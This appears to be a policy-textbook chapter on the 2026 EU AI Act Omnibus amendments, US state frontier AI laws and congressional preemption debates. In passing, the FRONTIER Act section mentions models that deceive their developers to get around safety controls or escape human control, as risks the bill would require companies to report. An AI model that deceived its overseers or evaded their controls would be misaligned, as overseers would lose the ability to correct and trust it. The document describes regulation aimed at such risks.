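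Supporters of a delay could point out that the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready and some countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the duties. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, insists that the Commission was not backing down from the rules. Companies also had plenty of opportunity to make their case at the Commission's five "reality check" meetings on the Omnibus, where industry representatives were a large majority, according to reports cited by Fudan University.

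The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards and guidance were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months. Parliament and the Council accepted a delay but insisted on fixed dates, so the Commission could not decide when the duties would apply. They also resisted some other changes. Under the original Act, a company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but the Council restored it after the EU's data protection authorities objected.

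Parliament and the Council also added a ban on "nudifier" tools and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. They were responding to events in the winter of 2025–26, when users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created huge numbers of sexual images of real people. They could act quickly because they added the ban to a bill meant to loosen the Act instead of waiting for a new proposal.

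On 26 March 2026, Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. The Council had agreed on its position two weeks earlier, with the same new dates for high-risk systems, so the trilogue looked likely to be easy.

### Why the talks stalled

The remaining dispute was about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. An annex to the Act lists these laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, a company has to follow both the product law and the Act's high-risk duties. For products covered by Section B, most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the Commission is supposed to write AI requirements into the product law instead. Parliament wanted to move the Section A laws to Section B.

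Manufacturers said that two sets of rules added costs without making products safer. Opponents replied that the products would have no AI rules until the Commission had rewritten each law. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, warned that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". The head of the committee writing the technical standards feared that the change would undo years of work, which could have further delayed the already late standards.

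The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed the manufacturers. He promised German chief executives that he would seek exemptions for industry, according to *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. His party belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that pressed for the change in Parliament. But his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, disagreed. Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote to their colleagues in Brussels the day before the trilogue and urged them to resist, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Although the Social Democrats could block a German law, they could not stop Merz from lobbying in Brussels.

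The talks collapsed on the night of 28 April after 12 hours. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that European companies that had prepared for the law now faced "regulatory chaos" (quoted in Foo, 2026, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*).

### How the August deadline produced a deal

If the negotiators failed to agree, the high-risk duties would apply from 2 August without the standards. The status quo would therefore become stricter without a new vote. Nearly all the negotiators disliked that prospect, since Parliament, the Council and the Commission had all accepted a delay before the talks broke down.

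A deadline pushes negotiators to agree, but the terms depend on who would lose least by missing it and who can find allies in time. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the left in Parliament had concentrated on the nudifier ban and expected the governments and the Commission to stop the exemption for products. But Merz lobbied both, the Commission's opposition began to soften, and France and Italy moved towards Germany's position.

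These were the same three governments that had resisted the rules on models in 2023. They had 46.84% of the population by the Council of the EU's 2026 figures, so they again needed only one more government to block a deal. Most other governments still opposed a broad exemption, and the two sides settled at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. Machinery was the only one of the twelve product sectors to be removed from the Act's direct control. Siemens and the Dutch company ASML had called for this change (Reuters, 2026). Germany had hoped for more but planned to accept the result, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

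The deal resembles the two-issue trade in the worked example on duties and preemption. The right got an exemption for machinery, the left got the nudifier ban, and both wanted the delay. Neither side was very pleased. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions in June, compared with 23 abstentions in March.

The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. They went from Commission proposal to signed law in less than eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. The Commission had proposed changes to data protection law on the same day, but Parliament was still working on those when it passed the AI amendments. Nothing would happen automatically if the data protection talks dragged on. Those talks also deal with more contentious questions, such as how far companies may use personal data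 to train AI, so the deadline explains only part of the difference in speed.

### The dates now in force

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates and attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready in time.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
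| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudifier tools and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

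Frontier developers gained little from the Omnibus. Their duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and since August the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, also became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU. The Omnibus probably kept the model rules partly because they already applied and most large developers had signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. The manufacturers' complaints were about the high-risk rules.

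The changes disappointed people who wanted a looser law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mostly provided more time. Caroli agrees that the core duties have not changed in substance, but she considers it a qualified success that negotiators met the deadline and kept the changes narrow.

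Both descriptions understate the delay, because for some systems it amounts to a permanent exemption. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date when the rules start to apply to it falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's regulation, a company can also keep selling new copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The exemption will matter more for equipment that stays on sale unchanged for years than for software that companies often redesign.

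The argument over products is now before the Commission, which must specify by August 2027 where existing safety laws for products such as medical devices and toys protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's duties. Parliament or the Council can object to its decision. If the standards are late again, however, both must agree before the high-risk duties can be delayed further. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay.

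## Why did US states pass frontier AI laws before Congress?

California's law on frontier developers, S.B. 53, took less than nine months from introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature that September, compared with three years for the EU's AI Act. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Congress spent much of that time debating whether to override such laws and by early December 2026 had not passed one of its own.

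### Fewer obstacles and more attempts

Most US states have the same kinds of veto player as the federal government, with a governor in place of the president, but these players often have more similar policy preferences. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws. In all three states, a simple majority in each chamber can also pass an ordinary bill, whereas 41 US senators can hold one up.

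When one party controls both chambers, the governor is often the last veto player who might object. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes on S.B. 53 of 59–7 in the 80-seat Assembly and 29–8 in the 40-seat Senate. Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds that California requires to override a veto, but the legislature had not overridden a governor for more than 40 years.

Short sessions also force decisions. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, and the spring session in Illinois is due to end on 31 May. Congress sits for most of a two-year term and can put a subject off for months. But a closing date also helps opponents, because a leader who controls the schedule can kill a bill by keeping it off until the session ends.

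States acted before Congress partly because there are fifty of them. Suppose each state had a 5% chance of passing a frontier AI law in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would pass a law is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The 5% is invented, and states are not independent because they copy one another, but comparing Congress with whichever states moved first will always make states look fast. Most states had no such law by late 2026.

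One state's early law can matter a great deal if many leading AI companies are based there. According to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California is home to 32 of the world's top 50. A developer based in the state can't easily avoid its rules, and would gain little from writing separate safety plans for Californians and everyone else.

One-party control of a state government is not enough by itself to pass a frontier AI law. Democrats controlled California's government in 2024, when the state's first frontier AI bill failed, and Republicans controlled Utah's in 2026, when a similar bill failed there.

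### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote S.B. 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train, along with some cheaper models that other companies had made by further training those models. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled.

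CSIS notes that the bill also covered companies supplying computing power, which would have had to check who their customers were. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the whole system. Experts told CSIS that even committed supporters of AI safety in Europe would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

The industry fought SB 1047 hard, and 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation" and drive talent out of California, the law firm Linklaters reports. Anthropic was more favourable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom after Wiener amended the bill, saying that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, according to techyes' *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent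 AI researchers, openly supported the bill.

Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of danger. He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, so strict standards would apply even to "the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI's abilities were heading.

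But Newsom's veto message left room for a second attempt. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the objection about size was sincere, because Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later, supports this doubt because it also applies only to the largest models, and its duties don't depend on how people use them. His demand for evidence is more believable, since he had arranged for somebody to supply it.

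### The expert report and the second attempt

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, to lead the work. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

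*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It argued that evidence includes predictions as well as past harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it could kill people. It also gave newer evidence than Newsom had in 2024. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and several companies had reported that their models were getting close to being able to help novices make biological weapons.

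Bommasani and colleagues also argued that governments should use early policy windows to build in safety. They took the early internet as a warning that technical choices can persist long after their risks become clear. They advised a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their safety practices and the state would protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation and collect reports of harmful incidents.

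Wiener had already introduced S.B. 53 in January 2025, five months before the report's final text appeared, and the Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May. In July, after the report came out, legislators added a requirement for outside audits. According to San Francisco Public Press, this was the bill's strongest version.

S.B. 53 got weaker in the last weeks of the session. In August an Assembly committee, deciding in private which of 261 bills would go forward, released it with an amendment that softened it. Dozens more changes followed on 5 September. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles. Companies no longer had to report the theft of a model unless somebody had been hurt or killed. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the number of casualties that counted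 as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, campaign groups and academics. Nobody has taken credit for particular deletions. The governor's role in the talks matters because Wiener already knew Newsom would veto a bill he disliked, though there is little sign of Newsom's influence in the final vote.

| | S.B. 1047 | S.B. 53 |
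|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ operations | If training cost at least $100 million | Main duties if the developer earns at least $500 million a year |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish and follow a safety plan |
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers, auditors | Developers |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one |
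| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Blacked-out parts of a safety plan | Attorney general could read them | State has no right to read them |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in critical safety roles |
| Governor's decision | Veto, September 2024 | Signature, September 2025 |

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' recommendations and cites Congress's failure to act as a reason for signing it. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar praised the law in the announcement. The experts' report thus let Newsom sign a bill by the same senator without admitting that he had been wrong to veto the earlier one.

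Comparing the two bills can't show how much the report mattered relative to the lighter duties, because both factors changed from one bill to the next. The report's influence seems to have had limits, since legislators dropped the audit requirement even though the experts had recommended outside evaluation.

Anthropic gave Wiener technical help with S.B. 53 and publicly supported it, a firmer position than it had taken on the earlier bill. OpenAI did not endorse S.B. 53 and asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules.

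### New York's signature with conditions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed S.B. 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. This let Hochul say which version she would sign, so she was partly an agenda setter as well as a veto player.

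In the autumn of 2025, New York's bill still looked considerably tougher than California's. San Francisco Public Press wrote that the New York bill might have stood up better to lobbying. The bill allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and let officials read most of what companies blacked out of their safety plans. It also required companies to report an incident that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

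The final law is much closer to California's. According to CSIS, earlier versions covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and also "distilled" models, which developers train on a larger model's output, if they cost at least $5 million. Legislators probably added distilled models because of DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The final text drops distilled models and uses California's revenue test. It also no longer includes whistleblower protections or the outside evaluations.

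Some of Hochul's amendments broadened the law. It now covers the risk that developers lose control of a model, and its threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths instead of 100. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The amendments brought the law closer to California's by broadening some parts and weakening others, and on balance they made it less demanding.

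### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois went further than either state. Its law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state Senate passed the bill, S.B. 315, by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it 110–0, according to anintent (2026), a website that credits NBC News for the figures. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

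The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028. CSIS gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days in most cases, but da Costa, in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, gives it as 72 hours.

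Da Costa reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, although it had fought S.B. 1047 two years earlier and industry trade groups opposed the new bill. One possible reason is that California and New York had already imposed most of the same duties, so the Illinois bill required a smaller change than S.B. 1047 had. In the veto player model, each state law moves the status quo for a company that operates nationally. OpenAI may also have hoped that Congress would find it easier to adopt a text already shared by several states. Its split with the trade groups shows that industry did not act as a single informal blocker.

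In Connecticut, the governor signed another AI law, S.B. 5, even though industry representatives had asked for a veto. Opponents of S.B. 1047 had won in California because the governor there was willing to veto it.

### How Utah's H.B. 286 failed

Utah is a useful test because its bill came from the president's own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who had worked at Google, introduced H.B. 286 in January 2026. In 2024, Utah had already passed the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with it, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

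The bill covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties applied only to those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and, before releasing a new model, a summary of its risks. They would also have had to report incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there was imminent danger. The bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million after that. Employees who suffered retaliation for raising concerns could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

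Much of this resembled S.B. 53. The main addition was a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines a child safety incident as chatbot behavior that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe distress to a minor. Fiefia told the House that a teenager had used a chatbot to learn how to kill himself.

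| Date in 2026 | What happened to H.B. 286 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | A House committee recommends it 8–0, with two members not voting |
| 5 February | The House sets it aside without a vote |
| 12 February | The White House declares its opposition |
| 3 March | The bill goes back to the House Rules Committee |
| 6 March | The House files it among the bills that did not pass |

*Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence document from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, calls the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal argument. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said that White House officials had urged Fiefia several times in the previous two weeks to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Newsom's veto message had at least given Wiener objections he could try to meet.

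FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the House set the bill aside a week before the memo. Utah Public Radio reverses the order, putting the memo a few days before the House acted. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the state Senate, but it never left the House.

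The memo therefore can't have caused the first delay. Private pressure might have, since the conversations Axios describes seem to have begun around the start of February. House leaders said they had cancelled the vote because of unresolved questions, according to Deseret News (2026). They did not bring the bill back in the three weeks they had left after the memo.

Utah's leaders also had their own reasons. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, thought states should regulate the uses of AI that reach consumers and leave the underlying technology alone. House Speaker Mike Schultz was uneasy about states legislating on matters that touched national security. Utah's Republicans hadn't turned against AI regulation in general, since the House passed Fiefia's other bill, which set rules for companion chatbots, in the same weeks (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot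 and deepfake regulations advance*).

Even so, the White House probably acted as an informal blocker. A committee had backed the bill without dissent, but within days of the memo Mike McKell, the senator due to handle it in the upper chamber, was talking about being ready to "walk away". Although the president had no vote in Utah's legislature, he had ordered the Justice Department in December to challenge state AI laws, so the people who decided which bills came to a vote had reason to avoid a fight with him.

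Some other Republicans objected to the pressure. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that Republican state lawmakers signed a joint letter saying they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills.

On 23 June Fiefia challenged Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in a Republican primary and won by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5% to 30.5%, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Damon Cann, a political scientist interviewed in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), attributed the result to Fiefia's popularity, a wish for change and anger at McCay over a new state flag, so it shouldn't be read as a vote for AI regulation. But it does show that a Republican could defy the White House on an AI bill and still win easily among Republican voters.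 Broadband Breakfast describes Fiefia as a senator-elect, so he could bring the bill back in the Senate in 2027.

Adams, the Senate president, lost his seat the same day over his support for a large data centre. He too had worried about states having different AI rules. His defeat removed one of the people who could have kept a new bill off the Senate's schedule, although his successor may hold similar views.

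### Do state laws fragment the market or test ideas?

Adams's worry is the main argument against state laws. A company that sells one model across the country must follow every state's definitions, deadlines and penalties. If all fifty states write their own, companies will spend money and time on lawyers and compliance staff that could go into research. Some of the rules may also conflict. A state with a large market can also in effect decide how companies are regulated in other states, whose residents have no vote in its elections. Opponents who see AI as a race with China think these burdens also weaken national security.

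By late 2026, frontier AI laws still differed fairly little between states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states used the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. The laws are similar partly because lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills. They also apply to very few companies. San Francisco Public Press counts five under S.B. 53 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), all of which can afford lawyers.

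The next states may not follow the template. Michigan's bill, for example, would cover some models that cost only $5 million in computing power, if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the past year. States have also introduced hundreds of AI bills on other subjects, such as hiring and deepfakes. These bills affect far more companies and have much less in common, so the argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for them than for the frontier laws. Illinois's legislators evidently found that argument partly persuasive, because S.B. 315 stops the state's cities from regulating AI.

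The opposing argument, made by CSIS, is that states can try out ideas before the whole country adopts them. CSIS points out that Congress can now see which proposals attracted support and which, such as California's shutdown requirement, did not. Bommasani and colleagues also favour state experiments, provided the states work towards common rules.

So far, though, these experiments have mostly tested which bills can pass, and have produced little evidence about which rules make AI safer. Nobody will know how well the Illinois audits work until some time after they begin in 2028. Even then, comparing Illinois with states that don't require audits will be hard, because a company audited for Illinois will probably follow the same safety practices everywhere.

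The two defences of state laws are in tension. The more closely states copy one another, the less they fragment the market, but the less anyone can learn from comparing them. Illinois may have struck a reasonable balance by adopting the common template and adding one substantial requirement of its own.

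## Why has the US Congress not settled who sets AI safety rules?

Congress has to decide whether a federal law should replace state AI laws. Republican leaders and the White House have mainly wanted to override the state laws. Most Democrats and some Republicans have refused to give them up without strong federal rules in return, and a few would keep them even then. Each side has been able to block the other, so by early December 2026 Congress had neither overridden the state laws nor passed safety rules of its own.

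### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. According to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, by LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, the moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any rule about AI, and it offered no federal rule in exchange. Senators can't filibuster this kind of bill, so the Republicans, with 53 of the 100 seats, could have passed it without Democratic votes.

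As opposition grew in the Senate, supporters softened the moratorium. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, tied it to new federal broadband money and exempted "generally applicable" laws. It was unclear which laws that exemption would save. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans the unauthorised commercial use of a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators clearly passed it because of AI. LawAI expects courts would disagree about such cases.

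Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The filibuster played no part, so the pivotal players were Republican senators. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it when it was about to lose.

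Republican leaders tried again less than five months later. President Donald Trump asked them to pass a ban on state AI laws, either in the annual defense bill or separately, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering using the defense bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). The defense bill is must-pass, but senators can filibuster it, so Republicans now needed votes from seven Democrats. A 26 November letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, opposed the ban and noted that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states had passed AI laws.

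The ban didn't make it into the defense bill. Negotiators settle much of that bill in private, so no recorded vote shows who objected. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) concludes that a single influential legislator can easily sink a last-minute attachment like this, though he doesn't name one.

### Executive Order 14365 and the March framework

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

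An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. But the order could make state laws more expensive to defend. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

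The White House still wanted a statute, and on 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, House Republican leaders planned to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, hoping to attract Democrats.

Early in the year, Leicht had considered this route the most promising, because few legislators want to vote against child safety before an election. But he expected it to fail, and no preemption law followed. He reasoned that Democrats could probably get any law they were being offered from the next Congress, on better terms and with more of the credit, and could campaign against the Republicans' record on AI in the meantime.

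### The Great American AI Act

The next attempt at preemption offered Democrats new duties for AI developers in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. States would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Both the preemption and the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

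In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the sponsors presented the draft as raising the leading state laws to national standards, not as taking anything away from the states. The document said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it.

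Two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the draft. Opponents included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position before the draft came out. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the three-year freeze to fight state measures in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

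The most damaging opposition came from House Democrats. The co-chairs of their party's commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). One co-chair, Ted Lieu, had earlier led a bipartisan task force on AI with Obernolte. Democrats were the minority in the House and couldn't have blocked the bill there. But the sponsors needed at least seven Democratic senators, who were unlikely to support a text their House colleagues had rejected.

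The draft also covered too many subjects to move quickly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its provisions ranged from cybersecurity to teacher training, so a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved the bills it received in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

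Splitting a bill prevents one reluctant committee from holding up everything. It also breaks up the bargain, because a legislator who would accept preemption in return for worker training can no longer be sure of getting both. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

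| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, measured over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for an annual audit; register with the government |
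| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion, measured over 36 months | Let a licensed outside body judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

The FRONTIER Act would use the same compute threshold as California's S.B. 53 but a different test for large developers. S.B. 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers can avoid them. The FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory once it had spent a billion dollars and earned a modest income. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to act again if smaller models became dangerous.

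The annual audit would check whether a company followed its own safety plan, much as the Illinois law does. The outside body for very large developers would have the harder job of judging the plan itself. It would assess whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, through weapons, serious crimes by the model or the model's escape from human control.

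The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report more than California's S.B. 53 does. They would have to report whenever a model is stolen, while S.B. 53 requires this only if someone has been hurt or killed. They would also have to report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

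The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could restrict or suspend its training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

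This would limit the government as well as the companies, because no one else in government could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. But officials already have other ways to restrict models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That suspension relied on export controls, so the FRONTIER Act might not have prevented it.

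Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate the people and companies that use AI. This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's, and the change won some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft's preemption, backed the new bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

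The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers the California, New York and Illinois laws. A court might hold that they impose no new obligations because they predate the bill, but Trahan's summary names all three as examples of what the clause is aimed at. Timing is also a problem. In a statement also on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and US agencies missed many of their deadlines for implementing Dodd-Frank.

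### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced in July, Section 9(b) would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won control of both chambers, Trahan released a revised summary that would let states keep or pass stricter laws, while the federal rules would replace weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet published the full text.

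A federal floor also raises the legal question of which law is stricter. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but set lower fines. The state's deadline would survive if a judge compared each duty separately, but it might not if the judge compared the laws as a whole.

The revision also changes who has reason to vote for the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add duties for companies that use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. In the earlier example with two issues, a player who wanted fewer duties accepted more of them in exchange for preemption. Trahan's revision increases the duties and removes most of the preemption that such a player would get in return.

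On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, whose text they had yet to finish. It would require safety plans and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Her support shows that a federal floor can attract a Republican, though she is the bill's only Republican sponsor so far.

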